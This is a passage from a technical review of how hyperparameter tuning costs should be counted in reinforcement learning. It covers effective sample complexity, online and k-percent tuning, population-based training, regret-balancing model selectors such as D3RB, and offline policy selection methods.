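Here V_t is the expected return of configuration θ's policy at episode t. An algorithm with many configurations must split the budget among them, so only the early part of its learning curve counts. With 81,000 episodes in total, an algorithm with 81 configurations is scored on its first 1,000 episodes, and one with 9 configurations is scored on its first 9,000. Multiplying by |Θ| puts the two scores on the same scale.

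Real tuning would normally go worse than either measure suggests, because both use the best configuration's curve as though the researcher had known in advance which it was. The second also assumes that every other configuration earned just as much reward while being tried.

The amount of tuning data counted against an algorithm also depends on choices that have little to do with the algorithm itself. Tang and Zhang gave each hyperparameter three values, so four hyperparameters make 81 configurations. With five values each, as in the PPO sweep by Adkins and colleagues, the amount would be almost eight times as high. Hyperparameters left at their defaults add nothing to the total, even though someone once used data to find those defaults. The effective area also depends on T, because a small budget favours algorithms that learn quickly from the start and a large one favours those that end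 up with the best policy.

### The MuJoCo experiment

Tang and Zhang applied the measures to four related algorithms on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: Hopper, Ant, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. All four algorithms update the policy using PPO's objective, but they estimate the advantage of an action differently. The advantage is how much better the action turned out than expected.

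GRPO subtracts the average return from each return and divides by the standard deviation. It has no second network to predict returns, so it needs only a learning rate for the policy and a coefficient that encourages exploration. Plain PPO subtracts a predicted return, V(s), so it also needs a learning rate for the network that makes the prediction. PPO with generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines prediction errors from many successive steps, and a hyperparameter λ controls how quickly their weights fall off. The fourth algorithm adds a normalisation step to GAE.

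| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 9 |
| Plain PPO | 3 | 27 |
| PPO with GAE | 4 | 81 |
| PPO with GAE and normalisation | 4 | 81 |

Each configuration had ten runs of 3 million steps on every task. Measuring how much data tuning requires therefore took 9,900 runs and 29.7 billion steps of interaction.

Tang and Zhang first asked which hyperparameters are worth tuning. For the two algorithms with four hyperparameters, they let some vary from task to task and fixed the others at one value across all five tasks. Letting more hyperparameters vary usually made both effective measures worse. Tuning one or two was often better than tuning all four, and when only one could vary, the best choice was always λ. The result probably makes fixed values look somewhat better than they are, since they were chosen by their average performance on the same five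 tasks. Someone with a new task would have to choose them without that information.

Tang and Zhang then compared GRPO, plain PPO and PPO with GAE. PPO with GAE came first when they judged each algorithm by its best configuration, as is usual. When they counted tuning data against the algorithms, plain PPO came first on both measures and GRPO came last. They set the target return at the 90th percentile of returns across all algorithms and configurations. GRPO has few hyperparameters, but it never reached that target on two of the tasks, so its effective sample complexity there was infinite.

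The top ranking changed partly because the grids differed in size. PPO with GAE had three times as many configurations as plain PPO, so it had to reach the target in less than a third as many episodes to come out ahead. If λ is 1, the weighted prediction errors in GAE add up to the return minus V(s), which is the advantage estimate in plain PPO. Plain PPO is therefore PPO with GAE with λ fixed at 1, and the experiment compares fixing λ at 1 with searching over 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

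A practitioner could instead fix λ at, for example, the 0.95 that Vandergrift and colleagues used in their PPO experiments, a value outside that grid. PPO with GAE would then have 27 configurations, and the same amount of tuning data would count against it as against plain PPO. One could also tune λ alone and fix the two learning rates and the exploration coefficient, an approach that Tang and Zhang's own first analysis favours, and then only three configurations would count. The experiment gives good evidence that a full search over λ did not improve results enough to justify the extra data on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that plain PPO is the better algorithm.

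Tang and Zhang's preferred solution is to develop algorithms with no hyperparameters to tune, for which both measures would equal the ordinary ones. They note that such work is common in optimisation but still scarce in reinforcement learning.

### Tuning within a fixed budget

One can give each algorithm a fixed number of steps and require it to tune within them, instead of counting the data used at every point on a grid. Hakhverdyan calls this online tuning, as opposed to the usual "hidden" tuning done before the reported experiment. The tuner becomes part of the agent, and the learning curve includes performance under every bad configuration it tries.

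In the main experiments, each agent had 3 million steps for tuning and training combined. A Bayesian optimiser proposed a configuration, the agent trained with it from scratch for 200,000 steps, and the optimiser used the score to propose another. After 1 or 2 million steps (5 or 10 configurations), the agent started again with the best configuration and kept it for the remaining steps. Hakhverdyan tested SAC and PPO on five simulated control tasks, with 20 runs each, and tuned either the learning rate alone or a larger set of hyperparameters (five for SAC and seven for PPO).

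When SAC tuned only its learning rate on HalfCheetah, 2 million steps of tuning were enough to find values that beat the default. Tuning all five hyperparameters improved the results slightly on HalfCheetah but made them clearly worse on Walker2D, where the agent could not find a good combination in so few trials. PPO did about as well as SAC when both tuned only the learning rate, but fell far behind when it had to tune seven hyperparameters.

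This supports Tang and Zhang's general point without relying on a worst-case theorem, because only the trials the agents ran counted against them. Five hyperparameters with two values each would make 32 configurations, and SAC often needed only 5 or 10. PPO may have done poorly because it had more hyperparameters, but it also updates its policy less often than SAC, so 200,000 steps may be too few to tell good settings from bad. When Hakhverdyan repeated the experiment with trials of 500,000 steps and a correspondingly larger budget, PPO improved noticeably but still did worse than SAC.

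Restarting the agent after every trial throws away everything it has learned. Hakhverdyan therefore tried keeping the network weights and replay buffer when changing configurations. The simplest version failed on HalfCheetah because a bad configuration damaged the weights after about 500,000 steps and the agent never recovered. A second version returned to the previous weights and data whenever performance fell by more than 10%. With this safeguard, SAC did about as well overall as with restarts, but results varied a lot between seeds, and PPO did not benefit.

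The method requires someone to make choices before the agent starts, such as how long each trial should last and when tuning should stop, and these could become another set of hidden hyperparameters. Even so, a fixed budget has a practical advantage over the |Θ| charge. It rewards an algorithm for being easy to tune, whether because it has few hyperparameters or because most settings work.

### Tuning on part of a lifetime

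Some agents, such as one that controls a data centre's cooling, should keep learning for as long as they run. Researchers usually test such agents in fixed-length simulations and tune them over the whole length, so they choose hyperparameters that suit changes a real agent would not yet have met. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) propose that if an agent will run for n steps, researchers may train each configuration for only k% of n when tuning. They then fix the best configuration and run new agents with it for all n steps.

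The experiments used DQN on two tasks with lifetimes of 10 million steps, with the first 100,000 steps, or 1% of the lifetime (k = 1), used for tuning. In one task the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries of its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. In the other it balances a pole on a cart indefinitely. On both tasks, the agents tuned on 1% did well early on, but their performance then collapsed. Choosing the configuration by the area under the curve, by final performance or by the worst seed's performance did not prevent this.

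The choice of hyperparameters is a better explanation than unfamiliar changes in the environment. Such changes cannot be the whole explanation, because the rules of the pole-balancing task never change and the observations in the catching task had already changed about ten times during tuning. On the catching task, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. On the pole task, short tuning selected an exploration rate of 0.01, and full tuning selected 0.1. A short test favours settings that learn fast, including some that later become unstable. Mesbahi (2024), in a thesis with the same title, connects these choices with loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things. The decline depends partly on hyperparameters such as the optimiser's settings, and it may not show up in a short run.

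The researchers found the same pattern with longer tuning and with another algorithm. In a grid world where the values of some items switch every 150,000 steps, DQN tuned on 20% of its lifetime started better than an agent with standard settings but did worse overall. They also tuned SAC on the first part of a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second. The tuned SAC learned to walk faster than SAC with default settings, but then learned almost nothing about running. In both cases, good early performance did not predict good later performance, as Tang and Zhang's second premise allows.

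Mesbahi and colleagues argue that brief tuning does not always make agents do badly, since several simple modifications did well under the same restriction. For DQN on the pole task, normalising the activity in each layer of the network (layer normalisation) gave consistently good results. No modification worked everywhere. Layer normalisation failed in the grid world, where penalising weights for moving away from their starting values helped most. That penalty made SAC worse on the walking and running task.

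A later version of the work, *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), goes further and concludes that tuning over the full lifetime hid the difference between algorithms that the researchers wanted to measure. Algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime, but all the algorithms did equally well when tuning covered the full lifetime.

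The k% rule restricts how far ahead a researcher can look, but it does not limit the total amount of tuning. The values listed for DQN on the catching task make 960 combinations. Running each one for 100,000 steps with ten seeds would take 960 million steps, or 96 full lifetimes. Mesbahi and colleagues present the rule as a test of whether agents can cope with the future, not as a way to tune with little data. To account for the data used in tuning, one would need to combine the rule with a limit on total steps, as in Hakhverdyan's experiments.

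### When discarded trials cost something

All these proposals assume that the steps used for tuning should count against the algorithm. Vandergrift and colleagues argue that whether they should depends on whether the goal is to solve the simulator or to use it as a proxy for deployment. They define a simulator as software in which actions have no real consequences, so the user can run many copies, return to any earlier state, or try several actions from the same state. Someone who wants to solve the simulator should use all of these abilities, but when the simulator is a proxy, the agent should have a single copy and no way to undo its mistakes.

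An ordinary sweep breaks this restriction by resetting the environment for each new configuration and discarding the rewards from every configuration except the one it selects. On a real system, choosing a better configuration afterwards would not undo the harm done by a bad one.

Vandergrift and colleagues illustrate the problem with a researcher who has designed an algorithm for learning in deployment and wants to compare it with Rainbow in a video-game simulator. Following the procedure in the Rainbow paper, the researcher tunes the sensitive hyperparameters one at a time, trying every value in each one's range for 1 million steps, and then starts a fresh copy of the game with the best values. Rainbow itself does not require a simulator, but the tuned version depends on one, so it is no longer a suitable baseline for an algorithm that has to learn without trial runs.

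They make a similar point about parallel copies with an experiment on PQN, a relative of Q-learning. They counted one step taken in every copy of a miniature Atari game as a single step, and by that count PQN learned much more slowly with one copy than with 128. A practitioner who chose PQN for its speed in a simulator could be disappointed by how slowly it learns on a real system, which has no parallel copies.

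One objection is that readers can usually tell which purpose a paper serves. Vandergrift and colleagues agree that this is sometimes true, as with a simulator of a particular fusion reactor, but they cite Dreamer's work on Minecraft as a counterexample. Dreamer learns its own model of the game for planning, which would be unnecessary if the aim were only to solve an available simulator. Yet it trains on 64 copies of the game at once, which no robot could do. Another objection is that researchers should use whatever gives the fastest results and deal with real-world limits later. Vandergrift and colleagues accept this as long as papers state which results depend on a simulator's special abilities, so that others know what remains to be solved.

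They also reject the opposite extreme, that any method that exploits a simulator is poor science. Researchers have used simulators to find molecules that bind to proteins and new algorithms for multiplying matrices. In such cases only the final result matters. A failed trial harms nobody, and a researcher can delete it. These cases are the strongest objection to requiring every algorithm to account for its tuning data. Hakhverdyan likewise accepts hidden tuning when the aim is to learn how well an algorithm can eventually perform in a setting that allows many parallel runs.

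The reply applies to much of current practice. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*, call "train-then-fix" the current paradigm for deployed systems, although they want the field to move away from it. If engineers train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it, the failed configurations never run on the real system. The tuning still uses computing time, and Vandergrift and colleagues list total computation among the proper measures for work that aims to solve a simulator. A comparison of two algorithms for that purpose should therefore count the sweep in processor-hours. By that measure, a slow algorithm with few hyperparameters may lose to a fast one with many.

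Some cases fall in between. Vandergrift and colleagues describe a factory where an engineer can watch over a robot while it first learns, so that mistakes in this period do little harm and only later performance matters. Tuning during this period would also do little harm, but it would take up the engineer's time and the robot's. How much the tuning should count against the algorithm would then depend on how long the period lasts and how many configurations fit into it.

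## The case for letting a selector tune during training

If every tuning step counts, it makes sense to hand the tuning to a program with a fixed budget. The program decides which agents to train and for how long, and researchers report its total steps along with its results. *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Franke, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) calculates this total for random search by multiplying the steps on the best configuration's learning curve by the number of configurations tried.

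Such programs have one of two goals. In automated search, the goal is to have a good configuration or policy by the time the budget runs out. In online model selection, the goal is to collect as much reward as possible during training, so the reward lost while running a bad agent also counts against the program.

### Random search and early stopping

Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges the user sets, and trains an agent with it. Training twenty configurations for 1 million steps each takes 20 million steps, however many hyperparameters there are.

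Twenty trials can be enough because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much on a given task. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes et al., 2024), a benchmark for tuning methods, varied 10 to 13 hyperparameters per algorithm and found that typically only two to four had an importance of 5% or more. The important ones differed between tasks. Random search tries a new value of every hyperparameter in each trial, so 20 trials test 20 values of each important one, while a grid with three values per hyperparameter keeps repeating the same three.

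Bayesian optimisation uses as many steps per trial as random search, so it saves steps only if it needs fewer trials. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, point out that these optimisers typically begin with as many random trials as there are hyperparameters. With 11 hyperparameters and a budget of eight full runs, such an optimiser would use up its budget before it used its model to choose a trial.

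Early stopping makes the average trial shorter. In successive halving, many configurations train briefly, the worse half stop, and the rest continue until they have trained for twice as long. Suppose 16 configurations train for 125,000 steps, eight continue to 250,000, four to 500,000 and two to 1 million. This takes 5 million steps in total, compared with 16 million for training all 16 to the end.

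Successive halving can discard a configuration that starts slowly. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, with fewer configurations and longer first rounds in some of the runs. Later methods keep Hyperband's schedule but choose configurations more carefully. BOHB and SMAC use models of earlier scores, and DEHB uses an evolutionary algorithm that combines good configurations.

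The experiments with tuning on 1% of an agent's lifetime showed that early scores do not always predict later ones, so the first round should not be too small a fraction of the full run. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that good PPO configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones tended to decay soon after training began, although individual seeds were much less predictable.

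### Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) changes hyperparameters while the agents are learning. A group of agents trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. At regular intervals, the program evaluates the agents and replaces the worst with copies of the best, including their network weights. It then perturbs the copies' hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

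The best agent may therefore have trained with a high learning rate at first and a lower one later, a schedule that no search over fixed values could find. With enough parallel hardware, PBT also takes about as long as training a single agent, but it doesn't use less interaction than random search. Franke and colleagues ran PBT with 20 agents for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps, a total of 20 million steps, the same as their random search. On a single robot, the 20 agents would have to take turns.

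PBT has its own settings, and Chebykin and colleagues report that one of them, the interval between hyperparameter changes, strongly affects the results. They also report that no existing variant consistently beats the others. When the interval is short, PBT tends to favour settings that improve performance immediately. Their version starts with a short interval and restarts with a longer one whenever progress stalls, carrying over part of what the networks have learned. With a budget of eight full runs, it matched or beat five earlier variants, random search and SMAC on average over eight tasks, four in reinforcement learning.

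Researchers have recently used PBT to train language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) compared eight linked learners with eight independent runs on a set of logic puzzles. Both groups used 2,112 GPU-hours. The researchers used one set of puzzles for selection and another to measure the reported accuracy.

| Starting settings | Measure | Independent runs | PBT |
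|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | average of eight models | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Tuned by hand | model with best validation score | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Deliberately poor | average of eight models | 40.9% | 76.4% |
| Deliberately poor | model with best validation score | 45.9% | 76.7% |

PBT was valuable when the starting settings were poor. With well-tuned settings, it would have offered someone who needed only one good model almost no improvement over the best of eight ordinary runs. Most of the benefit came from copying weights, since a version that copied learners but never changed their hyperparameters still reached 70.1% from the poor settings. The 2,112 hours do not include the earlier trial runs in which the researchers found the good settings by hand.

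### Sharing experience across a population

In ordinary PBT, each agent learns only from its own data. Franke and colleagues developed SEARL, which puts all the agents' experience into one replay buffer. They used it to tune TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control, on five simulated robot tasks.

In each round, each of 20 agents acts for at least one episode and at least 250 steps, adding at least 5,000 steps to the buffer. The program picks the better agents and changes each one slightly, for example by altering its learning rate or adding units to its network. Each agent then trains on samples from the whole buffer, making one update for every two new steps in the buffer. After 2 million environment steps, each agent has made 1 million updates, about as many as in the other two methods.

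| Method | What it runs | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 20 configurations for 1 million steps | 20 million |
| PBT | 20 agents for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps | 20 million |
| SEARL | 20 agents with one shared buffer | 2 million |

SEARL reached the same returns in as little as a tenth of the steps. Its final performance matched or beat both alternatives on four of the five tasks. It did worse than random search on Reacher, possibly because episodes there are very short and the agents update less often than TD3 normally would. Removing the shared buffer hurt performance more than removing any other single part the researchers tested.

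The black-box lower bound of Tang and Zhang doesn't rule out this saving, because it assumes that agents cannot share data. The saving is only in interaction with the environment, since all 20 agents still do their own updates. Franke and colleagues don't expect the same benefit for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

### Automated search against hand tuning

In 2023 most papers still relied on hand tuning or grid search, and Eimer and colleagues tested whether automated search could do better. They used PPO on three simulated robots from the Brax library and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on three Procgen video games. The search methods had budgets of 16 or 64 full runs. IDAAC's creators had used 810 runs to tune it, while nobody had reported how the Brax settings were found.

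DEHB had a better average rank than the hand-tuned settings on both sets of tasks and at both budgets. With 64 runs, its average rank was 1.0 on each set, against 1.3 for hand tuning. Random search did worse than hand tuning and fell further behind with the larger budget. Each average covers only three environments and three repetitions of each search. The saving is also hard to state exactly because the searches scored each configuration on five seeds, so 64 runs would be 320 trainings if a "run" means one configuration.

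The same paper shows how much a search can overfit to its seeds. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing itself upright, Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on a single seed and tested the chosen configurations on ten others. Lower scores are better.

| Search method | Cost on the tuning seed | Cost on test seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 |

DEHB won on the tuning seed but lost badly on the test seeds. It tries many configurations in short runs, which probably gave it more chances to find one that suited that seed. Tuning on three seeds reduced random search's test cost to 99 but raised DEHB's to 381, so a few extra seeds do not reliably solve the problem. Like Patterson and colleagues, Eimer and colleagues recommend separate test seeds and equal tuning budgets. They also want papers to report the search ranges, the budget and both sets of seeds.

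ARLBench, revised in March 2026, evaluates automated search more broadly and reports less favorable results. Becktepe and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC under 256 configurations with ten seeds each, on up to 21 environments. They then picked four or five environments per algorithm whose results best predict the average over the full set. Testing a search method on this selection with 32 full runs and ten seeds takes 937 GPU-hours, compared with 8,163 for the full set using a standard library.

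They then compared random search, PBT, SMAC, and SMAC combined with Hyperband. Each method had 32 full runs and scored every configuration on three seeds, and the researchers repeated each search five times. The two SMAC methods did best on average because they beat the others on DQN. On PPO no method clearly led, and on SAC random search did about as well as SMAC, although SMAC usually beats random search in supervised learning.

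One reason may be that neighbouring configurations sometimes perform very differently. For DQN on a pole-balancing task, Becktepe and colleagues found settings with high returns next to settings that almost failed. A model that predicts a configuration's score from its neighbours' scores is little help there. But Eimer and colleagues had found that performance changed mostly smoothly when they varied PPO's hyperparameters, so the value of a sophisticated optimiser seems to depend on the algorithm and the task. Random search remains a strong baseline for any new tuning method.

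### How a selector chooses among learning agents

Online model selection starts with a fixed list of M base agents, each with its own configuration. In every round, a program called the selector picks one agent and lets it act for one episode. Only that agent learns from the episode. After T rounds, the system has used T episodes in total, including those used for tuning.

The selector's aim is to keep total regret low. Let v* be the expected return of the best possible policy. If agent i has played n_i episodes, its regret is n_i × v* minus the sum of the expected returns of the policies it used in those episodes. Total regret is the sum over all agents, so an episode given to a bad agent adds its full shortfall from v* to the total.

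Many learning algorithms improve at a rate that makes regret grow like √n. The *regret coefficient* measures an agent against this rate:

d_i = regret_i / √n_i

The definition also sets a small minimum value, d_min. An agent that keeps learning at the √n rate has a steady coefficient, but the coefficient rises for an agent stuck 0.2 below the best return. After 100 episodes, that agent has a regret of 20 and a coefficient of 2. After 10,000 episodes, it has a regret of 2,000 and a coefficient of 20.

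The selector can't calculate these coefficients because it doesn't know v*. Earlier methods required the user to supply a regret bound for each agent, which hardly anyone has for a deep network. In *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023) introduced doubling data-driven regret balancing (D3RB), which estimates the coefficients from observed returns.

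D3RB gives every agent an estimated coefficient d̂_i, which starts at d_min, and calculates a *balancing potential*:

φ_i = d̂_i × √n_i

An agent's potential is the selector's current estimate of an upper limit on that agent's regret so far. In each round, the selector plays the agent with the lowest potential. Playing an agent raises its potential, so the others eventually get another turn.

After each episode, D3RB runs a *misspecification test* on the agent that played, to check whether its estimate is too low. Let u_i be the agent's total return, and let b_i be a margin for chance, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n_i. The estimate fails if some other agent j satisfies

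u_i/n_i + b_i + d̂_i/√n_i < u_j/n_j − b_j

If d̂_i were large enough, v* would be at most the left side. v* is also at least the right side, which is a cautious estimate of agent j's average so far. When the left side is smaller than the right, both bounds cannot hold, so d̂_i is too small and D3RB doubles it.

For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the margins for chance are small enough to ignore. Agent A has averaged 0.8, while agent B has averaged 0.5 over 400 episodes and has an estimated coefficient of 2. The left side for B is 0.5 + 2/20 = 0.6, which is below 0.8, so B's estimate doubles to 4 and its potential rises from 40 to 80. If A's estimate stays at 2, B won't get another turn until A has had 1,600 episodes in total, when A's potential also reaches 80.

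B remains a candidate, whereas earlier balancing methods would have eliminated an agent that failed the test. This matters when an agent starts badly and improves later. However, D3RB never lowers a coefficient estimate, so an agent that improves late keeps its high coefficient. A related method, ED2RB, estimates the coefficients directly from the differences in average return and can revise them downwards.

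### How the episodes are divided

Because the selector always plays the agent with the lowest potential, the potentials stay close together. If d_i√n_i is about the same for every agent, then n_i is proportional to 1/d_i². Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, state this as a rule for each agent's share of the episodes:

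share_i = (1/d_i²) / (1/d_1² + … + 1/d_M²)

With coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, the terms are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which add up to 1.3125, so the shares are 76%, 19% and 5%. An agent with twice the coefficient gets a quarter as many episodes.

The rule is an approximation, although Afshar and Pacchiano write it as an exact equation. Their proof relies on potentials that are equal only to within a factor of three. Since the number of episodes depends on the square of the potential, the ratio between two agents' shares could differ from the rule by a factor of nine, even with perfect estimates of the coefficients.

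### Experiments with D3RB

Afshar and Pacchiano tested D3RB on four Atari games with three DQN agents that differed only in network architecture. Trained alone, the second agent was the best, and the third failed on almost every game. D3RB performed about as well as the second agent alone, with no advance information about which agent was best. The table shows how it divided the rounds.

| Game | Agent 1 | Agent 2 (best alone) | Agent 3 |
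|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

D3RB always gave the agent with the best architecture the largest share of rounds, but it never settled on that agent, and on three of the games the other two got more than half of the rounds. Even on Pong, if the allocation rule held exactly, the other agents' coefficients would have been only about 1.7 times the best agent's. Still, training all three agents separately for the full length would take three times as many episodes.

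In a second experiment, Afshar and Pacchiano compared six selectors on three simulated robot tasks. The base agents were five copies of PPO with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.000001. One selector was UCB, a standard method for bandit problems that picks the option with the highest plausible average reward and assumes that each option's average stays fixed. UCB led early in training and then levelled off, because it settled on a step size that worked well at first and rarely tried those that became better later. D3RB and ED2RB kept exploring and finished ahead of the other four.

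UCB failed because a learning agent's average return changes. Both experiments used only three seeds, so small differences between the selectors mean little. Afshar and Pacchiano compared D3RB only with other selectors and with single agents. They didn't test it against random search or PBT with the same number of episodes, which is the comparison someone with a fixed budget would most want to see.

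Pacchiano and colleagues had earlier tested D3RB and ED2RB on six small bandit problems, with 100 repetitions each. One of the two had the lowest regret on five of the problems, and UCB had the lowest on the sixth. In one problem the base agents differed only by chance, and D3RB still had much lower regret than a single agent. Some runs of an unreliable algorithm go well and others get stuck, and a selector can move its episodes to those that go well.

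Afshar and Pacchiano calculate how many copies this takes. If each copy independently fails with probability γ, all M copies fail with probability γ^M. With γ = 0.3 and four copies, that probability is below 1%.

### The price of a long list

D3RB comes with a guarantee. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret after T rounds is at most

d\*M√T + d\*²√(MT)

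Here d\* is the coefficient of the best agent on the list, the agent whose coefficient stays lowest throughout training. That agent alone would have a regret of at most d\*√T, so using a selector multiplies the regret bound by M + d\*√M.

The first term arises because the potentials stay roughly equal, so each of the M agents may build up about as much regret as the best agent's limit, d\*√T. The second term arises because the selector compares agents with the best average it has seen rather than with v\*, and that average is too low while the best agent is still learning.

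For d\* = 2 and three agents, the factor is about 6.5. Average regret per episode shrinks only as 1/√T, so the selector could need about 42 times as many episodes as the best agent alone to guarantee the same average. The selector did far better than this in the Atari experiment, so the guarantee is a poor predictor of performance with only a few agents. The factor's growth with M is more worrying, and Afshar and Pacchiano themselves call it a barrier to using these methods on a large scale.

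Even so, they describe D3RB as optimal, while Tang and Zhang write that a gap remains between D3RB's guarantee and the known lower bounds. Both statements are defensible because they concern different parts of the formula. Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that no selector can in general guarantee regret that grows more slowly than d\*²√T. If M is fixed, D3RB's guarantee grows at this same rate in d\* and T, so it is optimal in that sense. Pacchiano and colleagues had been more careful, noting that their result matches earlier ones except for the exact dependence on M.

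Tang and Zhang care most about M, the number of configurations, because it grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. When the best agent's regret is d\*√T, their lower bound for black-box tuning is d\*√(MT/2), which grows with the square root of M, while D3RB's guarantee grows linearly with M. The table compares the three formulas for d\* = 2, in units of √T and without constants.

| Agents on the list | D3RB's guarantee | Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound | Tang and Zhang's lower bound |
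|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 81 | 198 | 4 | 12.7 |
| 625 | 1,350 | 4 | 35.4 |

With 625 configurations, as in the PPO sweep by Adkins and colleagues, the guarantee is almost 40 times the higher of the two lower bounds. Nobody yet knows whether a better selector could close this gap or whether the lower bounds are too low.

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) presents a selector for bandit problems that starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it after every reward. Its average regret is at most d\*M√T + √(MT). This improves the formula by removing the d\*² term, but the first term still grows in proportion to M. The guarantee also requires the starting distribution to be correct.

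In their experiments, letting the base agents learn from each other's data consistently helped. Sharing data also made SEARL efficient, but D3RB gives each episode to only one agent. Afshar and Pacchiano suggest using importance sampling to share episodes among D3RB's agents, although it can be very noisy when episodes are long. For now, these selectors suit a list of perhaps three to ten candidates. Someone still has to draw up that list from experience, logged data or scaling laws fitted to smaller runs.

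## The case for choosing hyperparameters from logged data

All the selectors above evaluate a configuration by running it. On a hospital ventilator or in a water treatment plant, even a short trial of a bad configuration could do harm. But such systems often have logs of what earlier controllers or human operators did and what happened next. Some researchers argue for using these logs to rank the candidates, then running only the top-ranked one or a short list on the real system.

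This would also resolve Tang and Zhang's concern, because a single log can be used to evaluate every candidate. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a method can accurately evaluate any one candidate policy from a log, choosing among many takes only slightly more data. The extra amount grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in supervised learning.

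What to estimate depends on whether the agent will keep learning after deployment. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, and the policy then stays fixed. The candidates are finished policies, and the task is to estimate each one's expected return from data that another policy collected (off-policy evaluation). If the agent will keep learning, the candidates are hyperparameter configurations, and the task is to predict how well the agent will learn with each one.

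### Importance sampling over whole episodes

Importance sampling multiplies the return of each H-step episode by the product of the importance-sampling ratios for its H actions, then averages the results over episodes. Like ordinary Monte Carlo evaluation, this method is unbiased and needs no model of the environment.

The problem is the high variance of the products. In the earlier example, the target policy goes left 80% of the time and the behaviour policy 50%, so the ratios are 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right. Suppose the agent makes this choice H times per episode and every episode has a return of 1 whatever the agent does. The correct answer is then 1, and all the noise in the estimate comes from the weights. The squared ratio averages 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36 per step, so the squared product averages 1.36^H. Since the average weight is 1, the variance of the weights is 1.36^H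 − 1.

| Choices per episode | Variance of one weight | Episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 468 | 47,000 |
| 50 | 4.75 million | 475 million |

A typical 50-step episode, with 25 lefts and 25 rights, has a weight of about 0.000014. The average reaches 1 only because a few rare episodes have enormous weights. With a few thousand episodes, the estimate would usually be well below 1.

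*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this variance limits the method to short-horizon problems. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias and requires choosing a cap. A better behaviour policy can also help, but it requires collecting new data.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) works with single steps instead of whole episodes. It estimates Q(s,a) on the assumption that the agent follows the target policy π after taking action a:

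1. Start with an estimate Q₀ that is zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, with reward r and next state s′, calculate the target r + γQ₀(s′, π(s′)). The next action is the one π would choose, whatever the log shows.
3. Fit a new function Q₁ to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on, for as many rounds as an episode has steps.
5. Average the final function over the starting states, using the actions π would choose there.

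Suppose every episode has one step in place A, then one in place B, with no discounting. In one logged episode, the agent goes left in A for a reward of 1, then right in B for 0. In another, it goes right in A for 0, then left in B for 5. The target policy goes left in both places. Importance sampling gives both episodes a weight of zero because the target policy would never produce either. FQE estimates in its first round that going left in B is worth 5, and in its second that going left in A is worth 1 + 5 = 6, the correct value.

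Combining steps from different episodes avoids the exponential variance, but it requires the fitted function to be accurate for every action the target policy would take. If the log had no examples of going left in B, the neural network's value for that action would be unsupported by data, and the next round would use it to estimate the value of A.

### Selection by Bellman error

Many offline agents learn a Q-function along with their policy, so one can also check whether that function is consistent with the log. A correct Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. The Bellman error is the average squared violation of this equation and is zero for the correct function.

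This error is hard to measure because a log shows only one of the next states that could have followed each action. The obvious substitute is the squared temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares each value with the reward and next state that occurred. Suppose a game begins in a position that leads with equal probability to a winning position, which gives a reward of 10, or a losing one, which gives 0. The table compares the correct values with a wrong set.

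| Values | Start | Winning position | Losing position | Bellman error | Mean squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6.25 |

The wrong values have half the TD error of the correct ones. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that the squared TD error equals the Bellman error plus the variance of the one-step target, which differs between candidates. Here the variance raises the TD error of the correct values because they reflect the difference between winning and losing. Removing the variance directly would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which real logs rarely contain.

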